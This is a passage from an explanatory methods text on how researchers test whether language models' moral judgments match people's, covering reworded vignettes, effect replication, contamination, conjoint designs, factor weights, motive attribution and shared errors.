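| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

On the original scenarios, the models did even better than Dillion's. On the reworded ones the correlations fell sharply, because people changed their ratings and the models mostly did not. A few of the scenarios show how this happened:

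| Person X ... | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| sets traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| sets traps to kill rats | 1.24 | −1.59 |
| campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| campaigns to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| cuts off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| cuts off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |

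GPT-4o-mini's rating changed more when cats were replaced with rats than for any other rewording, but it still rated the rat traps as unethical. It rated the two campaigns for prisoners almost the same. The rewording of the beard scenario changes what the person is trying to do, so it is relevant to the intent claim, and the model's rating moved by less than a tenth of a point. The person's purpose also changes in a scenario where someone finds an expensive briefcase and tries to locate its owner in one version and its key in the other. People's average rating fell from 3.36 to −0.47, while the model's rose slightly, from 3.64 to 3.74.

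Schröder and colleagues list the average rating of every scenario, so we can work out how hard the original test was. The 30 original scenarios are all plainly good or plainly bad, with no human average between −1.9 and 2.4. A program that gave one fixed score to the 16 good acts and another to the 14 bad ones would correlate with people's ratings at about 0.99, as well as the best models did. Within each group, GPT-4o-mini's correlation with people was much lower, at about 0.56 for the bad acts and close to zero for the good ones. Correlations tend to be lower when the cases are so alike, but the overall 0.99 is almost entirely due to telling good acts from bad.

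The mean absolute difference is more informative. For GPT-4o-mini, it was about 0.9 points on the original scenarios and 2.8 on the reworded ones. The model never moved a scenario between the good and bad sides of the scale, whereas people did so for eight of the 30.

It is less clear how far this result generalizes, because many of the reworded sentences are very odd. In one, a man blocks his wife from "leaving earth or interacting with aliens", and in another, someone closes an elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in. People may have no settled judgment about such things for a model to match. Their ratings of the sentence about the wife and the aliens averaged about zero but varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points.

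People may also have misread some sentences. They gave a positive average rating, 1.76, to someone who helped a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", which suggests that some of them read "across", as in the original. A model could make the same mistake, or treat an odd word as a typing error, since assistants often deal with users' typing errors. But odd wording can't explain every difference between the ratings. An ordinary sentence about somebody who always pays off debts before buying food for their children got −0.32 from people and 3.81 from GPT-4o-mini.

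Llama and Centaur were closer to people than GPT-4o-mini was. The correlation between ratings of the two versions was 0.80 for Llama and 0.83 for Centaur, compared with 0.54 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. After correction for the number of tests, neither model's correlation differed significantly from that of people, though with 30 scenarios only a large difference would have been detectable. A second analysis did find a difference, because separate lines for people and for each model fitted the ratings better than a shared line. Centaur's extra training on psychology experiments brought almost no benefit over Llama.

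Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalize by similarity of text, not of meaning. Their conclusion fits the GPT-4o-mini results on these scenarios, but it seems too strong for language models in general. All four models were small or old by the standards of 2026, and none was a reasoning model. Nobody seems to have published a replication with models from 2026. It would be cheap to run, and more informative if it used only ordinary sentences.

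### Replicating experimental effects

*Effect replication* means finding in a model the difference between experimental conditions that researchers found in people. It is less demanding than judgment match in one way, because the model's ratings can all be too high as long as the difference between conditions remains. It is also usually less demanding than factor match, since researchers tend to count an effect as replicated if it goes in the right direction and is statistically significant (large enough that chance alone would rarely produce it), whatever its size.

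Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight vignette studies with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat 70B. Agreement with people varied by experiment and by model, and GPT-4 agreed with people much more than the other models did. Even where models' answers correlated highly with people's, the models tended to exaggerate the effects. The researchers chose the studies for their importance and the availability of materials, and acknowledge that the choice wasn't systematic, so the results can't provide an overall replication rate.

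Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, sampled systematically, drawing 50 articles at random from five journals in psychology and management. These articles contained 156 vignette experiments, and for each one they collected as many model responses as there had been participants. Each prompt showed only one condition, so the model couldn't compare conditions and guess the hypothesis. The first two rows of the table cover effects that were significant in people.

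| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects replicated | 73% | 81% | 76% |
| Interactions replicated | 46% | 62% | 63% |
| Main effects significant in the model but not in people | 68% | 80% | 83% |

A *main effect* is the effect of one feature averaged over the others. Interactions replicated less often than main effects. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) tested 133 published findings about media effects and found an even wider gap: 76% of main effects replicated (84 of 111), but only 27% of interactions did. Interactions are harder to replicate in people too, partly because detecting them takes larger samples.

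People blame an intentional harm more than an accident. This is a main effect, and a model might reproduce it simply by knowing that bad intentions are bad. People also give the outcome more weight when they rate blame than when they rate wrongness, which is an interaction between the outcome and the question. Replicating this interaction would be more impressive, and models are more likely to fail at it.

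The last row of the table gives the strongest reason to doubt that a replicated effect is strong evidence. GPT-4 produced significant results for 80.6% of all main effects, and people did for 73.4%. It follows that GPT-4 showed significance in about 85% of the cases where people did and 68% of the cases where they didn't. A significant result from GPT-4 was therefore only about 1.26 times as likely when the effect was significant in people as when it wasn't. Cui and colleagues suggest that the models' cleaner data may reveal real effects that were too small to detect in noisy human samples. That could be true of some effects, but only larger human studies could show which.

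The models' effects were also too large. Researchers often express an effect as the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of the answers, so an effect can look larger just because the answers vary less. If ratings differ by 1 point between conditions for both people and a model, but the standard deviation is 2 for people and 0.5 for the model, the effect is 0.5 for people and 2 for the model. Almeida and colleagues also cite reduced variation, but in the larger study the main cause was larger differences between conditions. For GPT-4, these differences were 147% larger than in people, while the standard deviations were 45% smaller.

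The reported results show no significant difference in replication rates for ethics, although the study's abstract lists it among the sensitive topics with lower rates. GPT-4 replicated 42% of main effects in studies involving race and 77% in the rest. With Claude, the corresponding difference was small and not significant.

Cui and colleagues may have helped the models by changing the prompts in about a third of the studies, after early tests showed that GPT-4 was overlooking parts of the scenario. They compare this to emphasizing important information for human participants. Studies with changed prompts replicated no better than the others, but they still obtained the high replication rates with prompts they had checked and, where needed, revised.

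### Disagreement between people

A model's average rating can match the human average even when its individual ratings differ from people's. Suppose half the participants rate an act 1 on a seven-point scale and the other half rate it 7, while a model answers 4 every time. Both averages are 4, but no participant gave that answer. To detect this, researchers have to compare the full distributions of answers. One measure is the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. In this example it is 3 points.

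Models' answers usually vary less than people's. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites six studies that found this. Almeida and colleagues describe an extreme form, the "correct answer" effect, in which an older OpenAI model answered questions about politics and moral philosophy almost as uniformly as people would answer 2 + 2. In the rewording experiment, people's ratings of the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 2.93, compared with 0.07 for GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings.

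Researchers can increase the variation in a model's answers by raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes the model choose less probable tokens more often. Almeida and colleagues did this with GPT-4. But as Cui and colleagues point out, people's answers differ because people have different personalities and experiences, whereas a model's answers vary around one central tendency. Asking a model ten times is more like asking one person ten times than like asking ten people. If a model's answers vary as much as people's only because researchers tuned the temperature, that is poor evidence that the two match.

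Disagreement between people also affects how well we can expect a model to do. *Krippendorff's alpha* measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, people who judged dilemmas about automated vehicles had an alpha of only 0.29. A model can't agree closely with all of these people, because they don't agree closely with one another. It could still match their average, which is fairly stable in a large sample, but on a divisive case the average may not reflect anyone's opinion.

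A medical example shows the same limit. In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, GPT-4o used doctors' notes to rate how ill patients were. Its agreement with the human raters, on a similar measure called kappa, was 0.88 for notes on which all three raters agreed and 0.79 for the larger set on which at least two agreed.

Someone testing whether a model's moral judgments match people's should collect fresh human ratings, with the same wording and scale that the model will get, and keep each person's answers. Published averages may come from a different population or a slightly different question, and they often leave out the distribution. A single human study can also be wrong, and Hullman and colleagues note that few comparisons of models with people account for error in the human results. If neither the model nor a new human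 sample shows a published effect, the model's result shouldn't count as a mismatch.

### Contamination and how to check for it

As noted earlier, a model's training data may include test material, a problem usually called *contamination*. The risk is serious in this field because researchers often reuse old vignettes. Of the 69 papers on models' moral competence that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 66 relied on fixed sets of cases, many of which are widely available. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human participants, in which only one study tested models on new scenarios.

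Comparing a model's moral judgments with people's raises a sampling problem. Researchers test some cases to learn about others like them. If the model saw the tested cases in training but not the others, its performance on the tested cases will overstate its performance on the untested ones.

Cui and colleagues tested for contamination in three ways, each time checking whether studies that GPT-4 was more likely to have encountered replicated better. The replication rate was 75% for studies from before 2022 and 68% for later ones, 74% for open-access articles and 65% for paywalled ones, and about the same for highly cited and less cited papers. None of these differences was significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the first two differences are in the direction expected from contamination, and a model can learn a finding from abstracts and news reports without seeing the article.

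Consistent judgments from newer models are also hard to interpret. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes a test that varied only the morally irrelevant details of a published scenario about insider trading. The changes severely affected four models, but three others, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS 120B, never broke the rule against insider trading in 27,000 trials. These three may recognize insider trading as wrong however it is described, or training may have taught them to recognize this scenario and refuse. More trials with the same scenario can't show which explanation is right.

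The simplest way to get cases that a model can't have memorized is to write them after its training cutoff and keep them offline until the test. Researchers can also use a model whose training data is public and search that data for the vignettes. Hullman and colleagues observe that this second method usually excludes the largest commercial models, which tend to imitate people best.

They also describe a method that works even if the model has memorized some of the cases. The researcher defines a complete set of possible vignettes and tests a random sample of it. For Grace's story, combining 10 relationships, 10 harmful substances and 10 settings with the four versions of belief and outcome would give 4,000 texts. Testing 200 of them, chosen at random, would provide an estimate for all 4,000, with a known margin of error. If the researcher tries out different prompts, she should do so on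 a separate sample. The conclusion then has a clear scope, though it covers only those 4,000 stories.

Rewording old vignettes takes less work, but someone has to check that the new version means what it should. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used a model to alter real dilemmas from an online forum, and two reviewers then read 100 of the results. Both reviewers found that all 100 preserved the central conflict, and 94% passed every check, including whether the text was coherent and natural.

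Automatic checks are less reliable for this purpose. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports an average computed similarity in meaning of 0.90 between original and altered dilemmas, and 0.27 between random pairs. Such a score can detect a rewrite that has changed the subject, but it might well miss the change from "shame" to "shave", which reverses the verdict while leaving almost everything else the same.

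### What success and failure establish

Suppose a model is tested on new cases with fresh human ratings, and its judgments come close to people's in rank order, level, spread and disagreement. This establishes judgment match for that version of the model, with that question, over the kind of case sampled. It doesn't show why the judgments match. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* calls the mistake of assuming it does "interpreting alignment as explanation".

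Research on models' moral competence is especially prone to this mistake because it focuses on verdicts. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 68 of the 69 papers tested models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard, such as crowdsourced or expert judgments. Only 33 asked models for a justification, and 28 checked whether verdicts stayed consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions.

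If a model fails on clear, ordinary cases, its judgments don't match people's over that range, and it can't stand in for human participants there. It could still match people in how it weighs factors or in the process it uses, but some failures make that less likely. For example, GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same rating to shaming and shaving, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was considering what the person intended.

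A model can also match people's judgments well overall while being wrong about how much each feature counts. Hullman and colleagues explain that small errors can badly distort an estimated effect if the errors vary with the feature under study. They cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an analysis based on those labels was off by roughly 30%.

The same can happen with the invented human ratings of Grace's story given earlier: 1.0 for the neutral act, 2.0 for accidental harm, 5.5 for attempted harm and 6.5 for intentional harm. Suppose a model gives 1.0, 2.5, 5.0 and 6.5. The correlation is 0.99, the mean absolute difference is 0.25 points, and no rating is off by more than half a point. But the model's weight is 1.5 for the outcome and 4.0 for intention, compared with 1.0 and 4.5 for people. Intention therefore counts about 2.7 times as much as the outcome for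 the model, compared with 4.5 times as much for people.

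## Testing whether models weigh the same factors as people

Ordinary cases are a poor test of whether a model gives enough weight to intention. People who set out to hurt someone cause injuries more often than people who don't, so a collection of real incidents will contain many deliberate injuries and many harmless acts, but few accidents and failed attempts. A model whose verdicts depended mostly on outcomes would therefore judge these incidents in much the same way as a person who cared mostly about intentions.

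### How correlated features hide different weights

Suppose people give intention a weight of 0.8 and outcome a weight of 0.2, while a model does the reverse. Intention (I) and outcome (O) each score +1 when bad and −1 otherwise, and each is bad in half of the cases. People's condemnation of a case is then 0.8I + 0.2O, and the model's is 0.2I + 0.8O.

Both features have a variance of 1, so the correlation between the two sets of judgments depends only on the correlation between the features, written ρ:

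covariance of the judgments = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 + ρ(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32 + 0.68ρ

variance of each set = 0.8² + 0.2² + 2ρ(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.68 + 0.32ρ

correlation of the judgments = (0.32 + 0.68ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ)

If the features correlate at 0.9, this comes to 0.932 / 0.968 ≈ 0.96. If they are independent, it comes to 0.32 / 0.68 ≈ 0.47. The table shows what the correlations mean for 200 invented cases.

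| Correlation between features | Neutral acts | Accidental harms | Attempted harms | Intentional harms | Correlation between judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95 | 5 | 5 | 95 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.47 |
| −1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −1.00 |

This model has the weights backwards, yet its correlation of 0.96 would pass for excellent agreement. Only ten of the 200 cases in the first row separate intention from outcome, so the model's errors on those ten hardly affect the correlation. In the last row, where every case separates them, the model condemns exactly the acts that people excuse. A high correlation on everyday cases is therefore almost no evidence for the intent claim unless the set contains many accidents and failed attempts.

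A regression could still recover the weights from the first row, because it estimates the effect of each feature while holding the other fixed. But the estimates would depend heavily on those ten cases. The standard errors would be about 2.3 times as large as with independent features (1/√(1 − 0.9²)), so the researcher would need about five times as many cases for the same precision.

### Varying the features independently

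It is usually better to write cases in which the features are independent from the start. In a *conjoint experiment*, a researcher lists the features that might matter and gives each case a random value on every feature. Cushman's three-feature design also made the features independent, by using all eight combinations. A dozen features produce too many combinations for one person to judge, so each participant sees a random sample.

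The usual measure of a feature's effect is the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE. For a feature with two values it is a subtraction:

AMCE = average answer when the feature is present − average answer when it is absent

If the answers are "yes" or "no", an AMCE of 0.25 means that the feature makes "yes" 25 percentage points more likely, averaged over all the other features. This is what we call a factor weight here. The subtraction gives this weight only because the values are random. In the confounded cases above, acts with a bad intention get an average condemnation of 0.98 from people (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) and 0.92 from the model (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), which makes it look as though intention had almost the same weight for both.

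To test the intent claim, a researcher could write versions of Grace's story that vary what she believes, what she wants, what happens to her friend, how well the two know each other, and something that shouldn't matter, such as the day of the week. People and the model would judge the same versions. The researcher would check whether each of the other features shifts both sets of judgments in the same direction, whether the relative sizes of those effects match, and whether the day of the week has no effect on either set.

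She would also have to compare interactions, because an average can hide them. For the invented model in the first table of Grace's story, a guilty belief added 1 point if the powder was sugar and 4.5 points if it was poison. With equal numbers of sugar and poison cases, the weight for intention is 2.75, far below the human 4.5. If the powder were poison in 90% of the texts, the weight would be 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.15, and the model would look almost human. An AMCE therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as the respondent, so a comparison between two respondents is fair only if both are given the same mix.

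### Early comparisons: MoCa and the Moral Machine

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimated AMCEs for 62 moral dilemmas from four earlier papers. In one dilemma, somebody can save others only by using physical force to kill a teenager who would die anyway. Twenty-five people answered yes or no to each dilemma, and two experts noted which factors it contained. The table gives the results for four of the five factors.

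| Factor | People's tendency | Models' tendency |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is a side effect, not a means | More permissible | No model showed a clear preference |
| The act requires personal force | Less permissible | Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 agreed with people |
| The harm would have happened anyway | More permissible | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude-v1 leaned this way much more strongly than other models |
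| The protagonist also saves herself | More permissible | Claude-v1 leaned this way; ChatGPT and GPT-4 leaned the other way |

The first row is closest to the intent claim, because someone who harms a person as a means to an end intends the harm, whereas someone who causes it as a side effect may only foresee it. The differences don't seem to come from misunderstanding the stories. When the researchers asked models to explain ten moral judgments that differed from people's, GPT-4 got the facts of the story right every time.

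Larger and newer models agreed with people more often overall, but their factor weights did not become steadily more like people's. Overall agreement was still low. GPT-4 matched the majority view, or the lack of one, on 42% of the moral stories. A program that called every story ambiguous would have scored 47%, because people were divided on 29 of the 62.

The weights also call for some caution. Nie and colleagues collected existing stories instead of generating them at random, so the factors may be correlated. If most of the stories that involve personal force also use the victim as a means, a simple difference in averages for either factor will include part of the other's effect.

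The Moral Machine avoids this problem. It began as a public survey about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which must kill one of two groups. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) used the survey's method to generate 50,000 dilemmas that varied nine features, including the number of people, their age, and whether they were crossing legally. It presented all of them to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and the smallest Llama 2 chat model, but only 10,000 to GPT-4 because of the cost.

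Most of the models preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. On other features, the models' preferences were the opposite of people's. People slightly favor athletes over obese people, for example, whereas every model except Llama 2 slightly favored obese people. Preferences also differed in strength. People only mildly prefer saving women over men, but this preference was one of the three strongest effects for GPT-3.5.

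Takemoto suggests that models may make more uncompromising decisions than people, but part of the difference could come from averaging. If 60% of people always save the younger group and 40% always save the older one, the average effect of age is only 0.2, even though each person follows a firm rule. A model that always saved the young would have an effect of 1.0. It would be no more uncompromising than any of those people, but its effect would not be reduced by averaging opposing choices. Comparing a model with individual participants who have each judged enough cases would separate how firm people are from how much they agree.

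An AMCE can be misleading as a measure of preference. PaLM 2 slightly favored saving the smaller group, but when Takemoto prompted it for reasons, its answers often included the false claim that this choice would lead to fewer deaths. If that explanation reflects what produced the choice, PaLM 2 prioritized saving more lives, as people do, but miscounted. Refusals can also distort the estimates. Llama 2 gave a clear answer to only about 80% of the dilemmas, and if it avoided some kinds more than others, the features would no longer be independent in the remaining dilemmas.

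None of these models is current. The experiment on option labels described earlier, which also used self-driving cars, gives reason to doubt that the models would weigh the factors the same way if the prompt changed. The Moral Machine also has no feature for intention, since nobody in its dilemmas means to hurt anyone.

### When one feature changes the meaning of another

Later results suggest that larger models can reproduce some interactions too. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson, 2025) compared models with 1,854 people on decisions about social media posts. *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (Davidson, 2025), which apparently used the same participants, describes the design in more detail and also compares people's response times with the length of models' reasoning. Davidson created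 210,000 images of invented posts, covering every combination of the author's identity, slurs, cursing, topic and signs of popularity such as the number of likes. Each participant read a policy on hateful content, saw 15 random pairs of posts, and chose the post in each pair more likely to violate it.

Members of some groups have reclaimed slurs once used against them, so the same word can be insulting from one author and friendly from another. A system that gave each slur a fixed score would miss this. According to *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, GPT-4o took the author's race into account when it judged racist language and reclaimed slurs, much as human annotators do. Davidson likewise reports that the larger models in his study made decisions that were sensitive to context and closely aligned with people's.

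This is better evidence of factor match than another replicated main effect, because models in the large replication studies most often failed to reproduce interactions. But Davidson also found persistent biases about particular words and demographic groups, especially in smaller models, and some models responded strongly to visual cues about the author's identity. Prompting could increase the models' sensitivity to context but couldn't eliminate it.

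The task is also only an indirect test of the intent claim. Participants and models applied a written policy that roughly specified what to look for, and someone could follow the policy without thinking the post wrong. The identity of the post's author is at most a clue to what they meant by the word, whereas Cushman tells readers what the agent in each story wants.

### Same verdict on the whistleblower, different motives

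People often have to infer what somebody intended, and a model may reach the same verdict as they do while inferring a different intention. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested this with a story about a hospital doctor, Dr. Schmitt, who bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr. Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities, or a national newspaper.

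The human ratings came from an earlier study by other researchers, which had two samples of 125 and 742 people. Each participant read one ending and rated Bauer on a scale from 1 to 6. Twelve statements concerned Bauer's motives, three for each of four kinds: duty ("wanted to do the right thing"), prosocial ("wanted to help others"), self-interested, and competitive ("wanted to harm others"). Another sixteen concerned character traits such as honesty, kindness and loyalty. Wu and Dreher gave the same material to five models. Each model answered 200 times per ending for each sample, in the role of participants who varied in age, gender and student status.

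The models broadly reproduced people's ranking of Bauer's character across the four endings, generally rating it highest when Bauer reported the fraud to the hospital or the authorities. Their average character ratings for the endings correlated with those of the smaller sample at 0.90 to 0.95. The table shows how much the ratings rose or fell when Bauer reported the fraud in any way rather than keeping quiet, using the version of the story that the smaller sample read.

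| Rating | People | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.61 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +0.62 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +3.93 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +0.62 |
| Prosocial | −0.01 | +2.60 | +3.52 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +0.65 |
| Self-interested | −0.80 | −0.73 | −3.07 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −0.31 |
| Competitive | +0.66 | −0.15 | −0.38 | +0.49 | −0.20 | +0.26 |

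People rated Bauer as more dutiful and a better person for speaking up, but no more eager to help others. Every model rated Bauer as more eager to help after speaking up, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. The 95% confidence interval for this effect in people was −0.50 to +0.48, so even the smallest model effect lies outside it.

Wu and Dreher's averages for each ending show that the rise in people's ratings of competitive motives comes mostly from the ending in which Bauer told the press. People rated these motives at 2.06 when Bauer kept quiet, 1.98 when Bauer told the hospital, and 3.68 when Bauer told the press. GPT-4o's ratings were 1.61, 1.28 and 1.76, so it hardly shared people's suspicion that a colleague who goes to the press wants to hurt someone.

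Llama 3.1 8B, probably the least capable of the five models, was the only one that rated Bauer less helpful for going to the newspaper than for keeping quiet, as the smaller human sample did. But when given the larger sample's version, it rated him more helpful for going to the newspaper. It also rated his character almost the same for silence (4.09) and the newspaper (4.08), whereas people rated it 0.68 points higher for the newspaper. Its character ratings still had a correlation of 0.92 with people's, but a correlation based on four averages is a poor guide to agreement.

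Wu and Dreher then used a regression to measure how character ratings varied with motive ratings. Among people, each additional point of competitive motive was associated with a character rating about 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, holding the other motives and the ending fixed. In most of the models the association was weaker, ranging from 0.07 points lower to 0.01 points higher. The difference from people was statistically significant for four of the five models.

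The exception was Gemini, with a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. This result is unstable. Leaving out two endings for which Gemini's duty ratings never varied raised the p-value to 0.714. But when Wu and Dreher reduced the model samples to the size of the human ones, the difference was significant for Gemini in all 300 random draws, and for GPT-4o in only 59%. So the weaker link looks fairly secure for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, and less so for the others.

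These regressions don't show that anyone judged Bauer's character from a motive. Wu and Dreher warn that the associations identify neither a causal pathway nor the computations behind the ratings, because participants and models rated motives and character together. Someone who dislikes whistleblowers might rate Bauer as both spiteful and untrustworthy without inferring one from the other. The models also gave the highest possible rating very often, which limits how strongly their ratings could correlate. To find out whether a motive changes the character rating, a researcher would have to randomly vary whether the story includes it, for instance by adding to some versions that Bauer has wanted Schmitt's job for years.

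The two human samples also read slightly different versions of the scenario. In the smaller sample, the fraud had just come to light in the participant's own team. In the larger one, the participant had heard about it some time afterwards. The larger sample rated Bauer as 0.34 points less driven by duty, while no model's ratings differed by more than 0.07 points between the versions. The models seem to be missing a factor that people weigh, but the samples also differed in age and recruitment, and Wu and Dreher don't claim that the wording caused the human difference.

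The study used one story, and Wu and Dreher did not preregister the analyses. Even so, the prosocial result is large, appears in all five models, and would remain if the ratings were rescaled. It means that matching weights for stated intentions are not enough to support the intent claim. A model could treat a known wish to do harm exactly as people do and still reach different verdicts in practice because it attributes that wish to different people.

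### Finding the features in the first place

Vignettes also make it easy to notice what matters. Grace's story is a few sentences long, and nearly every detail in it is relevant. Kilov and colleagues call such cases "pre-highlighted". People who write these cases leave out irrelevant details, choose verbs like "steal" and "lie" that already suggest a verdict, and end by asking for one.

Kilov and colleagues compared six models with ordinary participants on 12 published vignettes. Each model or participant listed the morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion, and said what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. The human answers were the best of four to six for each vignette, so they set a higher standard than a typical participant's answer would. Four of the models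 still identified the relevant features better than people did. GPT-4o had the largest advantage, equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons with the human answers.

For a second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 new stories from unpublished material, removed morally loaded language, and hid the relevant features among irrelevant ones. Three models now did worse than people at identifying what mattered. The estimates imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about 41% of comparisons with the human answers, Gemini 1.5 Flash 45% and DeepSeek V3 47%. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did not differ significantly from people. Professional philosophers didn't either, although the researchers had expected them to do better.

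The drop is real but modest, and has several possible causes. The models might have done better on the first set of stories because they had seen them in training, whereas the second set was new. They might also have trouble with the irrelevant detail in the second set. The choice of judges could also have contributed, since most lived in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second. Testing new stories with and without irrelevant detail, using the same pool of judges, would separate these explanations.

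The 100 points record the importance a model assigns to each feature when asked, which may differ from the factor weights behind its ratings. A model could assign 80 points to Grace's belief and still produce ratings that depend mainly on whether her friend dies. Only varying the belief and the outcome would reveal this.

A factor's measured weight depends on how often a model detects the factor and how much the factor changes its rating when detected. Suppose Grace's false belief takes up one clause in a page about an office kitchen, and a model detects it 60% of the time. If the belief changes the model's rating by 4.5 points when detected, as in the invented human ratings, the measured weight will be 0.6 × 4.5 = 2.7. On the short version of the story, the same model would detect the belief every time and match people exactly. Researchers who claim that a model weighs factors as people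 do should therefore report whether those factors stood out in the text, and the better experiments will include both prominent and buried factors.

More realistic stories also contain more factors. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Haas and colleagues list "moral multidimensionality" among the main difficulties in evaluating moral competence, because competence depends on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral. Two models could match in how they weigh belief and outcome but differ in how they treat an apology, a promise or a broken law, and an experiment that varied only belief and outcome would not detect the difference.

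### Why matching weights do not reveal the process

A model could pass all these tests, with the right features, directions, proportions and interactions, and still not reach its judgments the way people do. The weights can be mistaken for the steps that produce a judgment, such as multiplying the intention by 4.5 and adding the outcome.

In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960), the psychologist Paul Hoffman argued that an equation could reproduce an expert's decisions without describing how the expert made them. Psychologists had begun to fit regressions to the decisions of experts, such as clinicians who assess people from test scores. The equations often predicted the decisions well, and their weights seemed to show what the expert relied on. Hoffman called such equations *paramorphic*, a term from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition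 but different crystal structures.

For example, imagine a judge who reads whether Grace meant to kill her friend. If she did, the judge gives a wrongness rating of 6 and stops reading. Otherwise, the judge checks whether the friend died, and gives 2 if so and 1 if not. A researcher who sees only the ratings fits a regression with additive effects of intention and outcome, and estimates weights of 4.5 for intention and 0.5 for the outcome.

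| Version | Judge's rating (fictitious) | Regression's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | 1 | 1.25 |
| Accidental harm | 2 | 1.75 |
| Attempted harm | 6 | 5.75 |
| Intentional harm | 6 | 6.25 |

The predictions are all within a quarter of a point of the ratings and correlate with them at 0.99. Yet the judge never adds anything, and half the time she doesn't learn the outcome. Real ratings are noisy, so a researcher using them could easily miss the discrepancy.

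An interaction term would let the regression capture that the outcome matters only when Grace is innocent. The regression would then fit the four ratings perfectly, but it would fit any four ratings perfectly because it estimates four quantities. The interaction suggests that the judge doesn't simply add intention and outcome together. It doesn't show that she considers intention first, because someone who looked at the outcome first, or who had memorized the four answers, would produce the same ratings.

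The same argument applies to a comparison between people and a model. If people follow the rule and the model computes the sum, they will have identical factor weights despite using different processes. Measuring the weights more precisely would not reveal the difference, because both procedures have the same weights.

A researcher could tell these two procedures apart by leaving out the story's ending. A judge who follows the rule can rate Grace after learning that Grace meant to kill, while a judge who adds has to guess what happened to the friend.

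## What shared biases and errors can show

Procedures that give the same correct answers may still produce different errors. There are many ways to add 47 and 38 correctly, so if two pupils both write 85, their teacher learns little about how they did it. If both write 75, they probably added the columns and forgot to carry the ten, because few other methods give that answer, though one pupil may have copied from the other.

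When a model and people make the same moral mistake, they may share a procedure, or the model may have picked up the mistake from what people write. Shared mistakes can be better evidence of a shared procedure than shared correct answers are, but only if a model that copied human writing would probably have made different mistakes.

### What counts as a moral error

Moral cases, unlike sums, often have no agreed answer. For example, people tend to blame Grace more if her friend dies, and philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. Researchers can avoid this problem by using either of two narrower definitions of error, which don't require them to know the right verdict.

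On the first definition, it is an error to change one's judgment when only an irrelevant detail of the wording has changed. An example is the switch from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" that changed models' choices in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. Whichever choice is right, a model that switches has got it wrong once, unless the options are equally good. (Giving the same verdict after "shame" has become "shave" is the opposite mistake, since the model ignores a change that matters.)

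On the second definition, it is an error to violate a principle one accepts. Suppose a participant agrees that luck should not affect how much blame anyone deserves, but blames Grace more when the powder turns out to be poison. Her ratings are an error, but they would not be if she thought that outcomes matter. The stories about harmless taboo acts in *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* could reveal an error only in someone who believes that harmless acts are never wrong. Researchers who use this definition have to find out which principles people and the model accept, preferably by asking after they have judged the cases, since stating a principle first may change the verdicts.

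### Measuring whether errors coincide

Two respondents can have the same error rate and still err on entirely different cases. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2020) measures whether errors fall on the same cases, a property called *error consistency*. The method comes from research on vision, and in one example people and image-recognition networks classified the objects in 160 images. The measure is *Cohen's kappa* (κ), which compares how often two respondents agree with how often they would agree by chance. Here they "agree" on a case if both are right or both are wrong:

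κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

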